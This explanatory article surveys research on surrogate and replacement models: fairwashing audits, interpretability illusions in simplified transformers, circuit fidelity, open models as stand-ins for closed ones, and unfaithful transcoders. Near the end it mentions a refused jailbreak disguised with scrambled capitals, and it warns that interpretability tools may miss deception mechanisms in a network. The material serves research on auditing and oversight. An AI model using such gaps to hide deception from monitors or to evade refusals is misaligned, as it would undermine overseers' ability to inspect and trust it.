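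On census data, the real model had an unfairness of 0.13, while the chosen surrogate had an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential feature in the real model and the least influential in the surrogate. On criminal records from Florida, unfairness was 0.17 in the real model and 0.080 in the surrogate, but the surrogate's fidelity was only 74.8%, low enough for a careful auditor to reject it. The real models in these experiments were random forests, though the method also worked on a neural network trained on the census data.

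Misleading one person is easier, because the surrogate only has to match the network's decision for that person and look fair among similar people. LaundryML found a surrogate with no measured unfairness for each of the 2,634 rejected women tested.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more widely in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets, four kinds of model and four measures of fairness. They fitted surrogates with the highest fidelity they could reach while keeping unfairness below a limit. The table shows the results for logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained.

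| Data | Groups | Neural network's gap in positive predictions | Fidelity of the fairer surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Women and men | 0.16 | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 0.09 | Above 96% |
| Reoffending in Florida | Black and white defendants | 0.28 | Above 81% |
| Credit-card default | Women and men | 0.03 | Above 90% |

The fidelity figures hold for every kind of model and every measure of fairness in that comparison. The credit-card result is the least worrying because the gap was only 0.03, so halving it hides very little.

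An auditor usually could not expose such a surrogate by testing it on people the company had not seen, because its fidelity and unfairness were about the same for them as for the people it was fitted to. Many surrogates also kept their fidelity when the researchers replaced the model being explained. One that matched a neural network on 95% of the census data matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, probably because models trained on the same data make mostly the same predictions. A company could therefore keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

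### Why there are so many surrogates to choose from

A surrogate with 95% fidelity on 10,000 people disagrees with the network about 500 of them, and the fidelity score is the same whichever 500 they are. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best one, and the surrogates in such a set can differ widely in fairness.

Hiding a gap takes surprisingly few disagreements. Changing the answers for a share $d$ of a group changes its acceptance rate by at most $d$. If the smaller of two groups makes up a share $q$ of the population, narrowing the gap by $\Delta$ therefore requires disagreement on at least

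$$q\,\Delta$$

of all people. Women make up about a third of the census data, so a surrogate could erase the network's gap of 0.16 with disagreements on 5.3% of people, all of them women whom the network rejects and the surrogate accepts. That would leave a fidelity of 94.7%. A simple surrogate will usually have other disagreements too, but the calculation shows that a high score does not rule out fairwashing. The smaller the group, the cheaper the deception. For a minority of 5%, erasing a gap of 0.2 costs only one percentage point of fidelity.

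Aïvodji and colleagues suggested measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given type that reach a given fidelity. They found a wider range in the census data than in the Florida data. An auditor could ask a company for this range rather than for a single surrogate. If the range runs from almost zero to the network's own unfairness, a surrogate that looks fair is no evidence that the network is fair.

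### Misleading explanations in a bail study

A surrogate can also hide which features a model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether this would change law students' judgement. They asked 47 students which facts a model should use to assess the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

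The researchers then used data on about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts that the students wanted it to use. The researchers wrote the model as a set of readable rules so that they could show it directly to some students, and they also fitted three surrogates to it. Then 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate and had to say whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

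| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the students' written reasons still depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. Each version had only about ten readers, so 9.1% and 10% each represent one person, but a gap as large as 9.1% to 88% is unlikely to be chance.

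The surrogate with the highest fidelity revealed the use of race and gender, so an engineer who maximized fidelity would have picked it. But its fidelity was only 0.7 points higher than that of the most misleading surrogate, and Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that the difference can be zero. In their proof, a permitted feature $x_1$ always equals a prohibited feature $x_2$. The model accepts when $x_2\ge 0$ and the surrogate accepts when $x_1\ge 0$, so they give the same answer for every person who exists, even though only the model uses the prohibited feature.

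To tell the two apart, someone has to run the model on an artificial case, such as $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly conclude that observed data cannot establish whether explanations from any method that treats the model as a black box are fair without assumptions about causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried letting people ask for explanations by race or gender. Only one of the six participants then trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are far too few to establish that the remedy works.

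### Catching a misleading surrogate

A surrogate that hides a gap must make different errors for different groups, so an auditor can look for such differences. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector that measures how much fidelity varies between subpopulations. The variation was significantly larger in fairwashed surrogates than in honest ones, and the detector also withstood an adversary who knew how it worked. But honest surrogates can also have large fidelity gaps, as in the law-school data, so an auditor who relies on this test may accuse an honest company.

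It is often simpler for an auditor to calculate the network's acceptance rate for each group directly than to infer it from a surrogate. The direct calculation requires the network's answers for members of each group, which the auditor would also need to compute fidelity by group. But it works only if those answers come from the network in use, and the company usually controls access to that network.

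Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that uses a fair surrogate to answer auditors and the real model to answer customers. They prove that an auditor who sees only the surrogate's answers cannot detect the substitution if those answers meet the fairness standard. They propose that the auditor also consult a second source that the company cannot manipulate, such as the service that ordinary users see.

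The method allows for some mismatches between the two sources. In a test on census data, the auditor inferred people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy, so even an honest company would produce mismatches in about 5.8% of checks, or about 7 in 127. A company that had altered 10% of the relevant answers would produce about 19. With 127 such checks out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the normal mismatch rate independently, because a company that supplied the estimate could inflate it to cover its changes.

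Some companies might instead manipulate the sample of data they give auditors. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tests whether auditors can tell a doctored sample from the original data. It reports that, on one data set, manipulation escaped detection when the sample contained 10% of the records but not 20%.

Others might wait until the audit is over. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that replaces the audited model with one that gives the same answers on every audited case and different answers elsewhere. Let $N$ be the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap between groups, $B$ the number of people audited and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. The company can then increase the gap by at least

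$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

Suppose there are two groups of 5,000 people and the audited model accepts half of each. The company can widen the gap by accepting the 2,500 rejected people in one group and rejecting the 2,500 accepted people in the other, so $N$ is 5,000. Even if the auditor checks 1,000 of these people, the company can change the answers for the other 4,000 and raise the gap from zero to 0.8. This assumes that the replacement can give any combination of answers. The linear models and neural networks in the researchers' experiments allowed less manipulation, and larger audits reduced it further without eliminating it. A fresh, unannounced sample from the deployed model would easily reveal a gap of 0.8, so auditors have good reason to check again after deployment.

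*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that when several auditors share the work, a single dishonest one can make a language model appear fair to the others by reporting invented results, without querying the model. Each false report looks like an honest one from an auditor who asked unusual questions. The proposed defence compares each auditor's reports over time, because a dishonest auditor has to keep changing them to cancel out the honest results.

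## Agreement on new kinds of input

A surrogate can also stop matching its network when the inputs change, without anyone trying to deceive. Suppose the hospital measured its tree's 99% fidelity on adults and then opens a children's ward. If no kind of patient is more than $w$ times as common among the new patients as among the old ones, then

$$1-\text{fidelity}_{\text{new}}\;\le\;w\,(1-\text{fidelity}_{\text{old}})$$

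because each disagreement becomes at most $w$ times as common. With $w=5$, fidelity on the new patients is at least 95%. But the old data contained no children, so $w$ has no limit and the inequality guarantees nothing about them. The staff need warnings most for such patients, because nobody has yet seen how the network treats them.

The direction in which the inputs change also matters. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for California house prices kept its fidelity ($R^2$) of about 0.65 in the richest 10% of cases but fell to 0.289 in the poorest 10%. Part of that fall may reflect less variation in the network's outputs there.

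### Simplified transformers and nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sentences of balanced brackets, such as "( [ ] ) { }", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then tested the networks on predicting the type of closing brackets at least 10 positions away from the matching opening bracket, which a network has to find to predict the right type.

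The trained networks seemed to do this in two steps. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the second layer, each position had a "query" and a "key", each a list of 32 numbers. The better a position's query matched an earlier position's key, the more weight, or attention, the earlier position got.

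Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the few directions, called singular vectors, that account for most of the variation in keys and queries across 1,000 training sentences.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those sentences into groups, then replaces each new key or query with the centre of the nearest group. Researchers build abstract models in a similar way.
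- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. It doesn't depend on any sample of data.

| Test sentences | Original network's accuracy | Projection and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with other bracket types | 100% | Close match | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Nearly 100% | Worse match | Close match |
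| Greater depth, up to 20 | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected network matched almost all of the original's predictions on structures seen in training. On unseen structures the two often disagreed, although the original still got nearly all of them right. Someone who studied the projected network would therefore have underestimated the original's accuracy on unseen structures.

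The errors suggest that the projection still captured whether a depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth. An even number of brackets always separates an opening bracket from its partner, so knowing whether the depth is odd or even rules out about half the candidates, which may be enough in simple sentences. In short sentences with unseen structures, the simplified networks usually gave the most attention to a position that was too early by an even number of places. On the deeper sentences, even an eight-dimensional projection did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

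Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original model may use extra directions to represent greater depths. Those directions hardly vary in shallower sentences, so a projection fitted to such sentences drops them. Including deeper sentences in the sample might help, but a feature can be essential for some answers and still account for too little of the variation to be kept.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well the original model would do on deeper sentences. The original sometimes gave the most weight to the correct bracket but still answered wrongly because it also gave some weight to others. One-hot attention removed the interference from those other brackets.

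Almost every new sentence from the training source has an unseen structure, because there are about 9.7 million ways to balance 30 brackets of one type. When the researchers drew such sentences, they got nearly the same results as on the longer unseen structures. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have revealed the projection's weakness, which was hidden in the test on seen structures, all of them short. Only the depth test went beyond the training source.

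### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection experiment on four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in code. They trained the transformers on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets up to three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. (A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer.) They counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified network. This measure can therefore show where the simplified network underestimates the original's accuracy, but not where it overestimates it.

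Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for predictions that follow a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, perhaps because these depend on many cues in the nearby text. The largest gap came from a head that seems to help copy repeated words. Keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions gave 75% agreement on repeated words in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

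Some changes of input caused no gap. Agreement was about as high on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other parts of human-written code also help predict the right bracket. In another test, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplifications matched them equally well on new combinations with the word "jump", but slightly less well on longer sequences.

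### Forecasts can be wrong in either direction

An engineer might use a simplified network to forecast whether the original will be dangerous in a new setting. If the simplification has lost features that the original needs there, as the projections did, the engineer may wrongly conclude that a harmful skill will not carry over. If it has removed a weakness, as one-hot attention did, the engineer may trust a safeguard that will fail. Both simplifications scored high on familiar inputs, so the engineer could not have known from those scores which error to expect. The same concern applies to distilled students whose training data contains no harmful requests.

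In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could answer correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some networks followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few gave answers that depended only on the first symbol.

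A surrogate that only counted would have had at least 99% fidelity to every one of these networks on the familiar strings, but zero fidelity on the new strings to any network that always followed the nesting rule.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, raises a similar concern about searches for deception. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a surrogate, they cannot conclude that the original network has none. If they do find one, they could check for it in the original, as Weiss and colleagues did with the errors their automata exposed.

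### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have since found similar gaps in larger models by studying circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers treat as its mechanism for a particular task. To test one, they replace the activity outside it with activity from a different prompt and measure how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

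Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for versions of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They used three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to name the object in a particular box. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

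Finding the circuit on a broader sample of inputs can help. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a circuit found on addition problems scored −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But an engineer can only include new inputs in the mixture after learning what they will be.

A circuit can also do far better than the network it came from. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, looked for circuits that would stay the same after small changes to the data used to find them. In their image experiments, they repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets of the images and kept only the parts that it selected consistently. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing one image would not change which parts they kept. They then tested the circuits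 and the full network on familiar images and on two harder collections:

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Stable circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| New conditions (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The researchers interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that the stable circuits capture the concept better. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The stable circuits were also the worst predictors of the full network's answers. On the difficult photographs, a circuit that is right 94% of the time and a network that is right 7% of the time can agree on at most 13% of images.

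### Forecasts that used the network's internal activity

Some forecasts based on familiar inputs have succeeded. Li and colleagues found that networks with an attention head that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. The head did not necessarily cause this behaviour, because networks with one common type of these heads became better at applying the rule to new strings when the researchers forced attention to be uniform.

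The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part of the network that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore matter a great deal on new ones. The forecast also relied on comparing hundreds of networks whose behaviour on the new strings was known, which an engineer with one large language model cannot do.

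Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when predicting whether its answers would be correct after changes in wording, language or format. They found where the model represented an important intermediate step on familiar inputs. For each new input, they copied the activity at that location into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the answers to the familiar inputs changed as the new input's intermediate step implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new input correctly.

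This method gave the best predictions on 8 of 10 kinds of change. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. When the names came from another language, the method separated correct answers from wrong ones with a ROC AUC of 0.997. The model's own confidence scored 0.767, down from 0.935 on familiar names. On longer inputs in another task, confidence did better, scoring 0.931 against the method's 0.860. For each new input, the method runs the original network several extra times to test whether a familiar mechanism still works.

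### Estimating and improving fidelity on new inputs

An engineer who has examples of the new inputs can measure fidelity directly by running both models on them. Measuring accuracy also requires the correct answers, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between networks can help estimate it. They compared many pairs of networks on familiar and new images. After a standard rescaling, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the points often lay close to a line:

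$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

The networks' accuracies followed nearly the same line, so one can estimate $a$ and $b$ without labels and use them to predict accuracy. For ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test images, $a$ was 0.972 and $b$ was −0.274. A network with 80% accuracy on familiar images should therefore have about 71% on the new ones, compared with 69% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

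The method worked poorly on images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line. An engineer could detect the lack of a clear line in agreement without labels. The close match between the two lines held only for neural networks, so the method does not extend to decision trees or linear surrogates. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

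A more pessimistic approach trains a "critic" that agrees with the network on familiar inputs but disagrees as much as possible on unlabelled new ones. The critic is in effect a surrogate designed to show how far fidelity could fall. Researchers can use the increase in disagreement to bound the network's error on the new inputs, if they assume that the true labels are no worse for the network than the critic's answers. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a better way to train the critic (the "surrogates" in its title are training objectives). Of the methods compared, this one found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of network and new data, and it gave more reliable error bounds.

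Engineers can also prepare a surrogate for changes in advance. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, introduced ROPE, which chooses the surrogate with the smallest error under the worst change in a specified set:

$$\min_g\;\text{mean over } x \text{ of}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\text{loss}\big(g(x+\delta),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\Delta$ contains small changes concentrated on a few features. This helps with the earlier example, in which a surrogate used a permitted feature that always equalled the prohibited one. If the loss is the gap between the two models' outputs and the objective is at most $\epsilon$, then changing one feature within the limits of $\Delta$ shifts the two outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. A surrogate that relied on the wrong feature could not satisfy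 this bound for a small $\epsilon$.

The researchers fitted surrogates to a five-layer network using data from one place and measured their fidelity on data from another. MUSE, in the table below, is an older method that explains a model with a set of rules.

| Method | Bail, another state | School graduation, another district | Diabetes, another county |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
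| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE's rule sets had the highest fidelity in the original place in all three cases and lost much less of it in the new place. But ROPE prepares a surrogate only for the changes that $\Delta$ contains. If $\Delta$ contains small changes to a few measurements, it might cover adult patients from the next county, but it probably wouldn't cover the children's ward.

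## Same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can match its network on every input anyone tries and still use different information. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, a surrogate that used only a permitted feature gave the same answers as a model that used a prohibited one. Large language models present the same difficulty. Many of the most widely used are closed, so outsiders can see their answers but not their internal activity. Researchers study open models instead and hope their findings also hold for the closed ones.

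### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a study by researchers at Meta, tested that hope on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Most of the analysis uses 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers summarized a model's answer to a prompt $x$ by its log-odds:

$$\ell(x)=\ln P(\text{true}\mid x)-\ln P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

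Anyone can calculate this for a closed model whose interface reveals the probabilities of its likeliest next words. (The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not.) To measure how much a sentence mattered, the researchers deleted it and ran the model again. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change:

$$\Delta\ell_i(x)=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without sentence }i)$$

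If a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 20%, the log-odds of "true" are about 1.39. If deleting one sentence makes the two answers equally likely, the log-odds fall to 0 and that sentence has an attribution of about 1.39.

For a surrogate $g$ and an original network $f$, the study defines two kinds of fidelity:

$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_g,\ell_f),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_g,\Delta\ell_f)$$

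Here $r^2$ is the squared correlation. Unlike the $R^2$ used for fidelity elsewhere, it ignores differences of scale, so a surrogate whose log-odds were always twice the network's would still score 1. Prediction fidelity compares the models' answers, and attribution fidelity compares which sentences those answers depend on.

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. The researchers repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks and on BoolQ with single words deleted instead of sentences.

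| Benchmark | Task | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences deleted | True or false | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, words deleted | True or false | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank from two options | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI (three rounds) | Does one text follow from another? | 0.44–0.53 | 0.27–0.31 |
| RACE | Reading questions with four options | 0.791 | 0.334 |

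The ANLI and RACE figures use a version of the correlation for more than two answers, so readers can compare them across a row but not with the other benchmarks. Results also varied widely between pairs of models. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama reached 0.956 for prediction and 0.826 for attribution on BoolQ, while the least similar pair had an attribution fidelity of 0.031.

Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement over sentences. The researchers ran every model five more times and found that even the noisiest pair could have reached an attribution fidelity of 0.913. To estimate how much the models would agree if they ignored the content of sentences, they shuffled attributions among sentences in similar positions, using prompts where the models gave the same answers. The median fidelity after shuffling was 0.175. The observed fidelity was 0.451, well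 above that level and well below 0.913.

### Agreement on the right answer

It is tempting to conclude that the models agree more about answers than about reasons, but part of the gap comes from how well they do on the test. Suppose that each model's log-odds are $+a$ when the correct answer is "true" and $-a$ when it is "false", plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ that the two models do not share. If the two answers are equally common, then

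$$F_{\text{pred}}=\left(\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

With $a=2\sigma$, prediction fidelity is 0.64, even though the models have nothing in common except that they usually answer correctly. Among questions with the same correct answer, prediction fidelity is zero. Attribution fidelity isn't inflated in the same way, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the $\pm a$ cancels.

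The real models show a weaker form of this effect. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. The medians over all pairs changed in the same way:

| BoolQ questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
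| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears within each answer class and reverses when both models are right. The reversal comes partly from selection, since keeping only the questions both models get right narrows the range of their log-odds, which lowers the correlation. *Surrogate Fidelity*, in an earlier abstract, called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for findings about mechanisms to carry over. The later results support "insufficient" better than "necessary", because models can agree fairly well about which sentences matter even when their confidence hardly correlates.

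### Attention and other internal signals

The researchers ran five of the models on their own hardware, so they could also measure how much attention each one gave to each sentence, averaged over its attention heads and layers. The models' attention patterns agreed closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers differed from all the others', distributed its attention similarly.

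Models can give the same answers without working alike. An open model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. One reason is that attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers tried to predict only the size of the effect, the share rose to about 20%, which is still low.

A second internal measure shows where the models part. A model's log-odds for two single-word answers equal the product $z\cdot v$, where $z$ is its final internal state and $v$ is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". If deleting a sentence shifts the state by $\Delta z$, at an angle $\theta$ to $v$, then

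$$\Delta\ell=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

The five models agreed much more on the size of the shift, $\|\Delta z\|$ (median $r^2$ of 0.843), than on its alignment, $\cos\theta$ (0.201). Shuffling the sizes among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt still left an $r^2$ of 0.681, so most of the agreement on size came from the layout of the prompt, not the content of the sentences.

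These results are a problem for anyone who chooses to study an open model because its internals are visible. When the researchers used open models to predict the attributions of closed ones, the best internal signal was alignment, with a median $r^2$ of 0.267. The open models' own attributions did better, at 0.404, and calculating them requires no internal access. An auditor who can measure attribution fidelity must also already be able to delete sentences from the closed model's prompts, so the auditor doesn't need a surrogate's attributions for those prompts.

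A surrogate could still save queries if the auditor knew when to trust it. The researchers used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to guess which sentence of the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts with the strongest single-sentence support for the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for random choice. In the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses were reliable.

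The study covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, while people mostly use language models for open-ended writing. Deleting a sentence can also produce an unnatural prompt, and two models may respond differently to it even if they process the intact passage in the same way.

### How replacement models work

The Meta study compared models that different companies had trained separately, so differences in how they work are no surprise. A replacement model should be more likely to share its network's mechanisms, because researchers build it from the network and train each new part on the network's internal activity.

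The method grew out of sparse autoencoders. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns a list of the network's internal activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $a$, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to recover $x$ from them:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

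Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(a)$$

where $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features become active. A small number of active features makes it easier for a person to work out what each one represents, for example by reading the texts that activate it most.

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network but not how the network computes the activity at the next. Transcoders are designed to describe that computation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with few active features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on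 language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's activity at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team trained one on a small 18-layer language model and another on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

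| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per word or word fragment | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalized) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model at once produced a model that chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because each new part receives slightly wrong input from the parts before it and was not trained on such input.

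To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model, which they correct for one prompt $x_0$. If an MLP's output on that prompt is $y(x_0)$ and the transcoder's prediction is $\hat y(x_0)$, they use

$$\hat y(x)+\big[y(x_0)-\hat y(x_0)\big]$$

They also hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. At $x=x_0$ the two predictions cancel and leave $y(x_0)$, so the local model's answer is always identical to the original's. This would be true even with a random transcoder, so the local model's perfect fidelity on its own prompt is not evidence that its features describe how the network computes its answer.

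The researchers use the local model to draw a graph of how the words of the prompt activate features, which activate other features and eventually produce the answer. The correction appears in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features but are themselves unexplained. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Attackers often write such unusual prompts, so error nodes may be most common in the cases that safety researchers most need to explain.

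### Low error with a different mechanism

Even where the error is small, the transcoder may produce the right output in its own way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network simple enough to understand completely. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i=R(x_i)+R(-x_i)$$

Here $R$ again replaces negative numbers with 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. Trained on this data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognized the repeated input and produced the whole answer at once. The original network has no such feature and treats the repeated input like any other.

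The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut. For the repeated input, computing each output separately takes three active features, one for each nonzero number, while memorizing the answer takes only one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the memorizing feature's activation is $R(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and that it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that each of these outputs depends on all three inputs.

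Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, as well as the output itself. The additional penalty is

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2$$

where $J$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. This removed the memorizing feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. ROPE uses a similar idea when it fits a surrogate to altered copies of each input. Olah describes the work as preliminary, and suspects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real networks, where neurons that represent several things at once add irrelevant terms to the derivatives.

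Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by replacing a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this in a small network with known logic. The training objective that Ameisen and colleagues use favors such shortcuts, because a feature already active in an early layer can contribute to later layers with little extra penalty, while a new feature in a later layer adds a penalty of its own.

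Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in a language model given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the network works through the chain. That mistake would matter to an auditor checking whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it.

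### The proxy fidelity problem

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, calls the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers may find features and circuits in a replacement model that do not exist in the original network, as with the memorizing feature. They may also miss a mechanism that the original has, so finding no deception in the replacement model does not show that the original network has none.

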